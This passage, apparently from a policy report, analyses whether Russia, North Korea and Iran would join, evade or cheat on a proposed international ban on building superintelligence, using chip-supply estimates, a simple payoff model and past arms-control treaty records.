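- Chinese companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents built for defence and critical infrastructure.
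- Beijing could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities. Chan notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.
- Exporters would face restrictions on some technologies for designing AI chips. This covers the know-how and not the sale of finished chips.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, is exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) confirms this exemption.
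- Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

The draft would hardly affect what holdouts can get today. Every model they have already downloaded is exempt, and APT28's hackers could keep sending requests to a Chinese model. The 2-trillion-parameter limit is nearly three times the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra, so a Chinese company could still publish a model much larger than any Sber has described in detail, unless the model's abilities were exceptional. The commerce ministry also says the list targets no particular country.

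China's proposed export controls matter mainly for future model releases. The public comment period closed on 15 November. AsiaOne reports that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licences, which suggests that Beijing wants some say before a powerful new model becomes public. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June 2026 on limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable ones in China. If Beijing chose strict limits before a ban began, holdouts would start the ban with older models.

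The table shows what holdouts could expect from China in each case, assuming that it enforced the rules if it joined.

| Supply | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Legal sales stop | Sales continue, if Chinese buyers leave any |
| Models already public | Still available | Still available |
| New, more powerful open models | None from large new training runs | Depends on Beijing's export rules |
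| Rented chips for large training runs | Inspectors look for them | Available if Chinese companies agree |
| Help from Chinese researchers | Illegal for banned work | Depends on Beijing |

If China stayed out of the ban, Russia, North Korea and Iran would hardly matter by comparison. China is one of the two leading developers, and it could reach superintelligence long before the states it supplied.

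China might also join the ban but enforce it loosely against partners such as Russia, or against North Korea, with which it has a defence treaty. The Russia Program argues that China publishes its models partly to make foreign developers dependent on them, and China may not want to give up that influence. But models that are already public give China little control over Russia, because it can't switch them off. Chips give it much more, since Russia will keep needing new ones. China also has its own reasons to be strict. Its power stations are as exposed to malicious software as American ones, and its commerce ministry said the October controls were meant partly to prevent the misuse of AI that writes and modifies such software.

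### Russia as a host for other people's chips

Russia could also get chips by letting foreigners bring them. In *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, Aris (2026) describes data centres in Siberia and the Russian Far East that attract Chinese customers with cheap hydropower and cold air. Electricity in the Far East's special economic zones costs 4.5 to 6.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in eastern China. A crackdown on illegal cryptocurrency mining has freed 1.5 to 2 gigawatts of power, enough to run more than a million H100s.

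Much of the Chinese business is ordinary. Carmakers such as Chery and Geely need local servers because Russian law requires companies to store Russian users' personal data inside the country. Alibaba and Tencent are reportedly exploring Russian cloud infrastructure, which is more relevant to the ban, but that doesn't mean they will install thousands of AI chips there.

The Kremlin wants American customers too. The New York Times reported on 27 November 2026 that Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, had offered to build data centres for China and the United States. The same day, he told Russian journalists that electricity for data centres could be three to five times cheaper in Russia than in other countries, according to Prime's *Россия обладает самой дешевой энергетикой для развития ИИ* (2026). Vesti's *Дмитриев заявил о мощном интересе партнеров из Азии* (2026) reports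 that on 1 December he predicted partnerships with Western and Asian companies and said permits might come faster than elsewhere. Dmitriev's job is to attract investors, and he named no customer in these remarks.

Cheap electricity is a weaker attraction than Aris suggests. By his figures, power for a 10-megawatt data centre costs about $475,000 a month in Siberia and over $1.1 million in Shanghai, a saving of roughly $7.5 million a year. A centre that size could run about 7,100 H100s, which would cost more than $220 million at MIRI's 2025 price. The yearly saving is therefore only about 3% of the price of the chips, and an investor could lose all of them to a seizure or an air strike. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that accounted for about 11% of Russia's capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026)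 reports that full repairs could take up to six months, and that Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customers' data.

American companies would also need Washington to relax its export controls before they could send advanced chips to Russia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks a company based in Russia could not have won a contract like Nebius's with Microsoft, because of sanctions and because no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its data. Chinese companies are likelier customers, and Beijing's draft rules would simplify their licences for running their own computing centres abroad.

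If they did come in large numbers, they could seriously affect the ban. A single 60-megawatt centre could hold about 43,000 H100s, more than the generous guess of 27,000 GPUs for all of Russia. If Moscow seized the chips and kept them running, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over two months. The owners would probably withdraw their engineers and technical support, which would slow the work, but Russia has people who have trained large models before.

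Hosting would also be a profitable way to free-ride. The more strictly members limited training at home, the more a company trying to escape the limits would pay for chips in a country without inspectors. MIRI warns that even member governments might secretly move research to such countries. A member that did so could supply the chips and experts Russia lacks in exchange for electricity and secrecy.

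MIRI's agreement would require each member to gather its chips in clusters under domestic control, so Chinese companies could not legally keep large clusters in Russia if it stayed outside the agreement. They would have to bring the chips home before the ban took effect, which would require Moscow's cooperation. North Korea, which is short of electricity, and Iran, where the war has already reached data centres, could hardly attract enough foreign chips to pose the same problem.

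## What would each government gain by joining, staying out or cheating?

MIRI responds to the fear of holdouts by arguing that no government that understood superintelligence would want to build it. This is a good argument against trying to build it, but a weaker one against staying out of a ban to avoid inspections or holding out for payment, which are more realistic aims for Russia, North Korea and Iran.

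### MIRI's argument from self-interest

MIRI sets out the argument in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's companion site. It has four steps:

1. Nobody is close to making a superintelligence follow its operators' intentions, so building one now would kill everyone, including the builders.
2. Governments take risks and fight wars, but they don't actively pursue their own destruction.
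3. A government that understood the danger would therefore have no reason to build superintelligence, and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.
4. A government that refuses and races ahead must have misunderstood the danger.

This argument depends almost entirely on its first step, that building superintelligence would kill everyone, which many researchers dispute. If that is true, the size of the potential gain doesn't matter, because nobody would live to enjoy it. MIRI thinks that people who expect defections imagine a different gamble, with a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It concedes that some state might believe those are the odds, and that some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble.

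For the second step, MIRI points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. The comparison only partly helps, because the ban requires governments not to build superintelligence at all, and North Korea did build its weapons. A government can benefit from nuclear weapons without using them, since they deter its enemies, but on MIRI's account nobody could safely build a superintelligence and leave it unused.

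A leader could also hear the whole argument and still go ahead. Some will doubt the danger, especially if they hear about it from the countries whose companies came closest to building superintelligence. Others may believe the danger is real but give it little weight, because they expect to lose power soon and care little about what happens afterwards. Others may plan to build something very powerful and stop just short of the dangerous point.

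That last plan assumes somebody can tell where the dangerous point is, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can do reliably. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, described a similar problem with climate change in a seminar summarised in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012). When nobody can say exactly where catastrophe begins, countries tend to agree on a weak common target. They may then promise less than the target requires and do less than they promised.

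MIRI replies that other governments can still deter a leader who doesn't understand the threat. Suppose the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said clearly that they would act in self-defence. Even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't want to defy that coalition.

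This example includes Russia among the concerned powers, so it assumes that the strongest of the three potential holdouts has already decided to support the ban. Deterring North Korea or Iran with Russia's help is much easier than deterring Russia.

### When would an attempt pay?

A simple model shows how a ruler's beliefs and the coalition's threats work together. An attempt to build superintelligence pays when

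s[(1 − q)G − qL] > (1 − s)P

Here s is the chance that the project finishes before the coalition stops it, and q is the ruler's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it does. G is the gain from a superintelligence that does what the ruler wants, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and P is the penalty if the coalition stops the project. The left side is the expected value of finishing, and the right side is the expected penalty.

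Suppose that G is 10, L is 100 and P is 1. If the ruler puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, finishing is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

The attempt is then worth making if 4.5s is greater than 1 − s, which means that s must be above 1 ÷ 5.5, or about 18%. The value of finishing falls as q rises, and reaches zero when q is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. If q is higher than that, an attempt is not worth making even if the ruler is certain to finish.

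The table shows the chance of finishing above which an attempt pays, with the same G and L.

| Believed chance of catastrophe | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 69% |
| 8% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

With these numbers, persuasion works better than punishment. Raising a ruler's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% rules out an attempt, while a tenfold penalty still leaves it worthwhile for a ruler who is confident of finishing. Rulers don't all need to share MIRI's near-certainty of extinction for the ban to work. The lowest penalty is most relevant to a state already under such heavy sanctions that more would hardly hurt. At that penalty, a ruler who believed the risk was 5% would need only a 4% chance of finishing for an attempt to be worthwhile.

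The 9% cut-off depends on how large the loss from catastrophe is relative to the gain from success. For rulers who expect their enemies to overthrow and kill them anyway, L might be only 20, which would raise the cut-off to 33%. The median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, but a ruler could accept that estimate and still be on either side of the cut-off.

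The model gives every alternative to an attempt a value of zero, although joining the ban and free-riding on it would bring different benefits. It leaves out the cost of the chips, the chance that the project fails without anyone noticing, and the value of a strong AI system that falls short of superintelligence. It also treats s and q as independent, but a project rushing to finish before an attack would probably take more safety risks.

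The most important omission is the fear that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. Take a ruler who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which rules out an attempt in the simple model. This ruler also sees an even chance that a member of the ban is cheating and will succeed, with the same 10% risk, and would value life under a rival's superintelligence at −5. Doing nothing is then worth

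−0.5 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5) = −7.25.

Finishing first is worth −1, which is bad but much better than waiting. If finishing first would stop the rival, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of finishing is above 1 ÷ 7.25, or about 14%. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore still want to race because it distrusts the members. Inspections in California and Beijing would discourage such an attempt as much as inspections in the ruler's own country.

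MIRI warns that if a state made a "dash for the finish line", other states with their own chips might doubt that anyone could stop it, and so abandon the agreement and join the race.

### Why one state can undo the ban

States that all want to avoid a disaster may still fail to cooperate. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players would guarantee a catastrophe they all had an interest in avoiding.

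Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. Each country would therefore like the others to do the work. This problem is more serious for some goods than for others. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many. Barrett classes nuclear non-proliferation and nuclear test bans as "mutual restraint" because they depend on countries not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a group that researches the future of AI, applies his classification to superintelligence. It argues that political leaders would be tempted to capture the benefits for their own side and would expect their rivals to do the same.

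A ban on superintelligence would rely on mutual restraint, as non-proliferation does, but it would be more fragile. Non-proliferation has survived North Korea's bomb. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, the ban would fail completely the first time anyone successfully broke it. Disease eradication has a similar weakness. Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that the whole effort fails if one country doesn't eliminate the disease.

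The smallpox campaign shows that a huge common interest is not always enough to secure cooperation. Eradication cost about $100 million once and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet the campaign nearly failed, and voluntary contributions trickled in even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa.

Barrett asks what the last infected country would do once all the others had eliminated the disease. If it would gain by eliminating the disease too, countries only have to coordinate. If it would prefer not to, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does best when the others cooperate and it doesn't, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. MIRI and its critics disagree on the same question about superintelligence. A ruler who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would be glad to stop once everyone else had. One who believed in the 5% gamble and expected to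 finish in time would most like the others to stop while he continued.

The better a ban worked, the more a government could gain by staying out. Barrett describes an agreement on Atlantic tuna whose members limit their catch so that stocks can recover. As the stocks recover, an outsider gains more by sending its own boats. Likewise, the longer the leading AI laboratories paused development, the greater the advantage an outsider could gain by overtaking them. Countries outside the tuna agreement also face the threat of trade restrictions, but these hardly affect a country that can sell its fish at home or to other non-members. Russia, North Korea and Iran have all had years of practice at trading despite sanctions.

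A state that can't build superintelligence can still gain by bargaining with the coalition. MIRI notes that even harmless non-members cost the coalition money, because it has to monitor them. A government that let inspectors in would reduce that cost and some of the members' uncertainty about what it can do, so it could ask for a share of the savings. Because its bargaining power comes from that uncertainty, a secretive country can have considerable leverage even with few chips.

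Barrett gives examples of both payments and hard bargaining. Under a 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying, through a fund that had raised $1.6 billion by 2006. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so poorer countries had two reasons to join. The United States withheld money from the United Nations to negotiate a smaller share of the budget, and got its share cut from 25% to 22%.

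The ozone treaty may be too hopeful a model. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that the banned gases had effective and fairly cheap substitutes, so giving them up cost little. Nothing comparable could replace the power some rulers might hope to get from superintelligence. The ozone payments also covered real compliance costs, whereas North Korea would have almost no AI industry to give up and would mainly be paid for its consent. Seeing this, a government that had meant to join without payment might hold out for an offer.

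### What could the coalition offer?

*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts scholars' explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. Pressure and norms have less effect on governments that already face heavy sanctions and widespread condemnation, so the coalition would have to rely mostly on security and on benefits it could withhold from outsiders.

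The main inducement MIRI proposes is access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The computing access would be cheap for the United States or China to provide. A thousand H100s running for a year supply 8.76 million chip-hours, worth $13 million to $26 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume.

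The offer of supervised access to other people's machines has two weaknesses. The owners could cut a state off whenever relations soured, and the state could instead run a good open-weight model on its own chips without permission. The offer would appeal most to a country with skilled researchers but few chips.

Sanctions relief would be worth far more but harder to deliver, because most sanctions on these three countries punish wars, weapons programmes and other conduct unrelated to superintelligence. A government that lifted them in return for an AI agreement would lose its leverage in those disputes. Membership wouldn't automatically let the three countries buy AI chips either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have the agency presume approval for AI chip sales between members, but it does not require any government to lift its own export controls, so the United States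 could accept Russia as a member and still refuse to let Nvidia sell to Sber.

Offering these governments a say in running the ban would cost the coalition no money, but it would mean giving up some control. The two MIRI drafts differ sharply on this point.

| | *A Tentative Draft* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
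| Russia's position | A permanent seat | No seat at first, though the council may invite it to discussions |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority vote | Both must agree, and either can veto the technical body |
| Assembly of all members | Yes, one vote each | No |
| Who pays the regular budget | All members | Council members |
| Details of declared training runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |

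Even the more generous version gives Russia less power than it has at the United Nations, where it can veto a resolution alone. On a council of fifteen, Russia would need the votes of seven other members to block an inspection of a Russian site. It would have slightly more influence over exemptions for large training runs, which need a two-thirds majority, because it could block one with five other members. North Korea and Iran could compete for the ten elected seats, which have two-year terms and are divided by region.

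Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if it suits their security and economic interests, and leave the council's final membership to negotiation. They expect the council might later admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". A government that wanted a seat would therefore have reason to acquire such leverage before the talks began, for example by buying chips or inviting foreign data centres.

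### Russia

Russia's best reason to join is that a ban would stop the United States and China from moving further ahead. The Carnegie Endowment lists Russia among the states that feel too threatened to consider giving up their nuclear deterrents, and Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine deterrence and encourage a first strike. An American superintelligence that could find submarines or disable missiles would threaten the main guarantee of Russian security. A ban would protect Russia's deterrent, and in exchange Russia would give up building a superintelligence of its own, which it probably couldn't do anyway.

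But a freeze would also keep Russia behind in AI. The United States and China could keep running models they had trained far above the ban's ceiling, while Sber could never lawfully train equally capable ones, regardless of what Russian law says about technological independence. Domestic politics would add to the resistance. MIRI expects AI companies to lobby against joining, and Sber's chief executive has better access to the president than most lobbyists.

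Membership would also be hard to reverse. *A Tentative Draft* would require a departing member to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, to hand over its larger clusters or make them permanently unusable. If Russia stayed out, it would still have its chips if the ban collapsed, rather than having to start again after leaving. A government that doubts the agreement will last therefore has a strong reason to delay joining.

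Russia could reduce this risk by joining and cheating. It could declare Sber's known clusters, hide several hundred other chips and keep a small team working on methods. It has the engineers to use the hidden chips, and membership might make chips easier to buy and divert. Several hundred chips are far too few for a frontier training run, so Russia would be insuring itself against cheating by others rather than seeking a quick victory. If Russia were caught, the council could demand that it surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Many former employees of Russian AI companies now live abroad, and the draft would protect and reward informants.

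If Russia stayed out, it would still have to obey the training limit to be left alone, but it would get none of the benefits of membership. MIRI also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, which would damage Sber's export plans in countries that had joined.

Russia has abundant electricity and territory, and using them to host foreign chips would bring in money and give Moscow something to bargain with. Kirill Dmitriev's offers to build data centres for the United States and China are commercial for now, but under a ban, the same offer to companies trying to escape the limits would alarm the coalition. Russia could then ask for a council seat with a veto, or for sanctions relief, in exchange for turning those customers away.

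An outright attempt to build superintelligence looks much worse for Russia. It would need years even to reach the late-2026 frontier, and its leaders would have to believe that the coalition would leave them alone for that long and that the resulting system would obey them. They would be more likely to try if they thought the Americans or Chinese were secretly doing the same.

Russia would probably gain by joining if it got a real voice on the council and reliable inspections of American and Chinese laboratories. It would have much less reason to accept the two-member council, because it would have to submit its larger training runs to American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body would share information about those runs with both governments. If Russia refused those terms, it would more likely be seeking better ones than starting a race.

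### North Korea

North Korea would give up almost no AI by joining, but it would have to become far more open. Under *A Tentative Draft*, a majority of the council could order an inspection of any suspected site, and the government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each member could face up to twenty such inspections a year but would have a say in who carried them out.

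The rules on informants might be even harder to accept. Members would have to protect people who reported hidden chips or banned research, and their families, from prison and other retaliation. They would also have to offer such people asylum and help them travel safely, so North Korea would in effect be promising some of its best-informed citizens a legal way to leave the country.

Supervised computing would give North Korea little reason to join, because it has stolen enough cryptocurrency to buy a thousand chips and would prefer to control them itself. It would value sanctions relief much more, but other states imposed the main sanctions because of its nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, North Korea feels too threatened to consider giving those up. The coalition would therefore have to reward a nuclear-armed state for restraint in AI alone, which would anger South Korea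 and Japan.

North Korea's easiest course is to stay out and build nothing banned. It already can't lawfully buy AI chips, so it would lose little from the ban's export controls, and it would benefit from any safety the ban brought without opening its borders. If China pressed it to sign, its natural second choice would be to join and cheat. A few clusters of under a hundred H100s each would be hard to find and could support its hackers, who don't need a frontier model. Its electricity shortage makes hosting data centers for others impractical.

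An attempt would make sense only to a ruler who was badly wrong about the danger or North Korea's chances. Kim Jong Un also has a lot to lose. In the model's terms, a ruler who expects to keep power for decades and pass it to his family has a larger L than one who expects to fall within a year. MIRI's argument from self-interest may work quite well on him if someone he trusts explains it.

The coalition might end up paying North Korea anyway. After the theft from Binance in October 2026, nobody outside the country can be sure that it won't buy a thousand H100s, or hasn't already. Kim could offer limited inspections in return for fuel, food or money, and the offer would have some value even if the inspectors found nothing. He would also have a reason to maintain the uncertainty, since a full inspection proving he had no chips would end his bargaining power.

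### Iran

Iran would benefit more than North Korea from supervised computing because it has many capable researchers but few good chips. A year's use of a thousand H100s would be worth between an eighth and a half of its reported AI budget of $50 million to $100 million. Iranian developers could also continue most of their present work under the ban, since building Persian versions of existing models takes far less computing than the ban allows. Relief from wider sanctions would be worth much more to the economy, and Iran has accepted limits in exchange for such relief before, on its nuclear program in 2015.

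The war makes the inspections dangerous for Iran. Members would have to give the agency a register of every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, with its location, the number and type of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers, and update it every ninety days. Iran would be sending the addresses of its best computers to an organisation that included the United States, during a war in which both sides have bombed data centres. *A Tentative Draft* requires the agency to protect state secrets, but Iran would have to trust it to do so when a leak could expose those sites to attack.

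Joining the ban while hiding a small cluster would be tempting for the same reason. Iran could put 96 A100s in a university building. These would equal about thirty H100s, well above the threshold for declaring a cluster, but Iran could claim that it had kept them back to protect them from bombs. It could lose its sanctions relief if they were discovered, however, and so few chips would bring it no closer to superintelligence.

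Staying out would let Iran keep the locations of its computing centres secret but leave it exposed to attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban. Any large computing centre would attract suspicion, even if it only ran chatbots. Iran could quietly stay out in safety only if it kept its clusters small, and small clusters are all it can manage at the moment. The war also rules out hosting computing centres for others.

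An attempt would be a worse bet for Iran than for Russia or North Korea. Further sanctions would hardly affect Iran's decision, so P might be low. But the chance of finishing would also be tiny, because American and Israeli intelligence already watch the country closely and both governments have shown that they will bomb it. The war might make Iran's leaders more willing to risk everyone's future, but they would still lack the computer chips for an attempt.

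Iran has good economic reasons to join and an immediate military reason not to. To get Iran to sign, a coalition would probably have to arrange a ceasefire first, or at least give a binding promise that no member would attack the sites on the register.

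## What do their treaty records and positions on AI rules suggest?

Russia, North Korea and Iran have all broken arms-control commitments, but each has also kept some for years. Russia usually signs treaties and has cheated most where nobody could inspect. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and never joined the ban on chemical weapons. Iran has stayed in its treaties but disputed what they require. Russia has opposed binding rules on AI weapons. None of the three governments appears to have said whether it would accept a ban on superintelligence.

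### Where Moscow cheated

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI development, because Moscow hid much of it in laboratories that looked civilian. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain, while it was expanding its programme. It did so largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

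In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for fourteen years. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to open its sites, but American and British visitors never got into the main military laboratories. The US government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

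The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, has much stronger inspections, but Russia appears to have cheated on it anyway. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stock, and in September 2017 the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of it. Five months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent from a secret Soviet programme. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 OPCW laboratories found a related agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings.

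The inspectors had done their job, which was to check what Russia declared. Novichok had been public knowledge since 1992, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, helped reveal it in the Moscow press. The authorities arrested him. The chemical treaty allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no member has ever done so, partly because members fear a diplomatic row if the search finds nothing.

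A ban on AI would depend on searches for hidden chips, similar to the challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it is a bad sign that nobody has used those. The AI inspections would also be harder to start. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, whereas *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a majority of the council to vote in favour.

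An AI agency would also have to protect itself from hacking. In April 2018, while the OPCW was examining the Salisbury poison, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters. An agency that kept a register of the world's large computing clusters would be at least as attractive a target.

### Where Moscow complied

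Moscow's record on nuclear missiles is better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by mid-1991. Each side observed the other's destruction of missiles, and American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory to check what left it. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) then limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, and both met that limit by the end of 2001.

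New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia and the United States both met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year, during which its officers could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them.

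In August 2022, Russia refused to let American inspectors return under the New START treaty. It suspended the treaty the following February, blaming American support for Ukraine in the war, but promised to respect the limits. The United States then said it could no longer confirm the number of Russian warheads, though it saw no sign of a large increase. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

These treaties bound Washington and Moscow equally and limited objects that the other side could count, and both features would matter for a superintelligence ban. Russia's compliance worsened after the counting stopped. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided, and Russia began testing a banned cruise missile around 2008. The United States publicly accused it of doing so in 2014. Inspectors can count large chip clusters much as they count missiles, but a small team working on better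 training methods would be harder to monitor, as a biological laboratory is.

Russia's suspension of New START is also a warning that it may use one agreement to retaliate in an unrelated dispute. A ban that needed to last decades would have to survive many such disputes.

### North Korea inside and outside the treaties

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but didn't let inspectors start work until 1992. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times over about three years. The agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected the waste from this work was kept. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. With one day of the notice left,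 it suspended the decision in return for talks with Washington.

Those talks led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In exchange, an American-led group promised two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

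Each side also fell short of its commitments. The fuel often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, a year before the first was due to be finished. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The United States confronted it in October 2002, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced its departure from the NPT in January 2003, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty's other members have never settled whether it left legally.

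The Agreed Framework gives some support both to people who think North Korea can't be trusted and to people who think it will accept limits in return for payment. North Korea kept the part of the deal that inspectors could watch and violated its spirit elsewhere. Under an AI ban, it might similarly take payment for letting inspectors seal one declared computing centre while buying chips for an undeclared one.

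Later bargains did not last as long. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to stop nuclear and long-range missile tests, and the United States offered 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Six weeks later North Korea launched a rocket meant to put a satellite into orbit and argued that this was not a missile test. If a ban prohibited only "superintelligence", a government could similarly argue that any large model it trained was not superintelligent. MIRI's proposed fixed limits on training computation would leave less room for that argument.

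North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that it has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Un's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died within the hour. The United States and South Korea blamed the North Korean government, which denied it. The United States added sanctions, but nobody forced North Korea to sign the treaty or admit inspectors.

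The other 193 parties have been able to tolerate that because one country's nerve gas doesn't make their own disarmament pointless. By contrast, *A Tentative Draft* compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the AI treaty with a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons.

### Iran's long argument with inspectors

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The IAEA investigated and found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years, including small experiments with uranium it had never declared.

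Part of the dispute was about what Iran had promised. The rules it had accepted required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could lawfully build much of Natanz without telling anyone. The undeclared experiments, however, were a clear breach. *A Tentative Draft* notes that the NPT left each country to settle the details of inspections with the IAEA. The draft AI treaty sets its main deadlines in its own text, which would make such disputes less likely.

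The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement in 2005. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003 and had done some scattered work after that. The agency had no credible evidence of such work after 2009.

The July 2015 nuclear deal is the best evidence that Iran will accept limits. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually need, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the usual gas form. Before the main sanctions were lifted, it shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the enrichment limits. Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected this each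 time.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them in stages, mostly openly. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That month the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, mainly because it had failed to explain uranium traces at old, undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

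The 2015 deal had an unusual enforcement clause that let any participant bring back the UN's earlier sanctions through a process no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Britain, France and Germany used it, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China said the step had no legal force. MIRI's larger council would also deny Russia a veto, but Russia could refuse to recognise the council's decisions, as it and China did with the renewed sanctions.

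Iran was still a party to the NPT when the new war began in February 2026, though inspectors hadn't been able to account for its highly enriched uranium since the previous June. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and Iranian politicians have threatened to do so for years. By staying in, Iran keeps its claim to a lawful civilian programme and can still threaten to leave.

Iran's behaviour between 2016 and 2019 suggests that it would keep to an AI agreement that included economic benefits and inspections. It would probably ask for the benefits before giving anything up, because last time it dismantled equipment first and lost the sanctions relief less than two and a half years later.

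### Washington leaves agreements too

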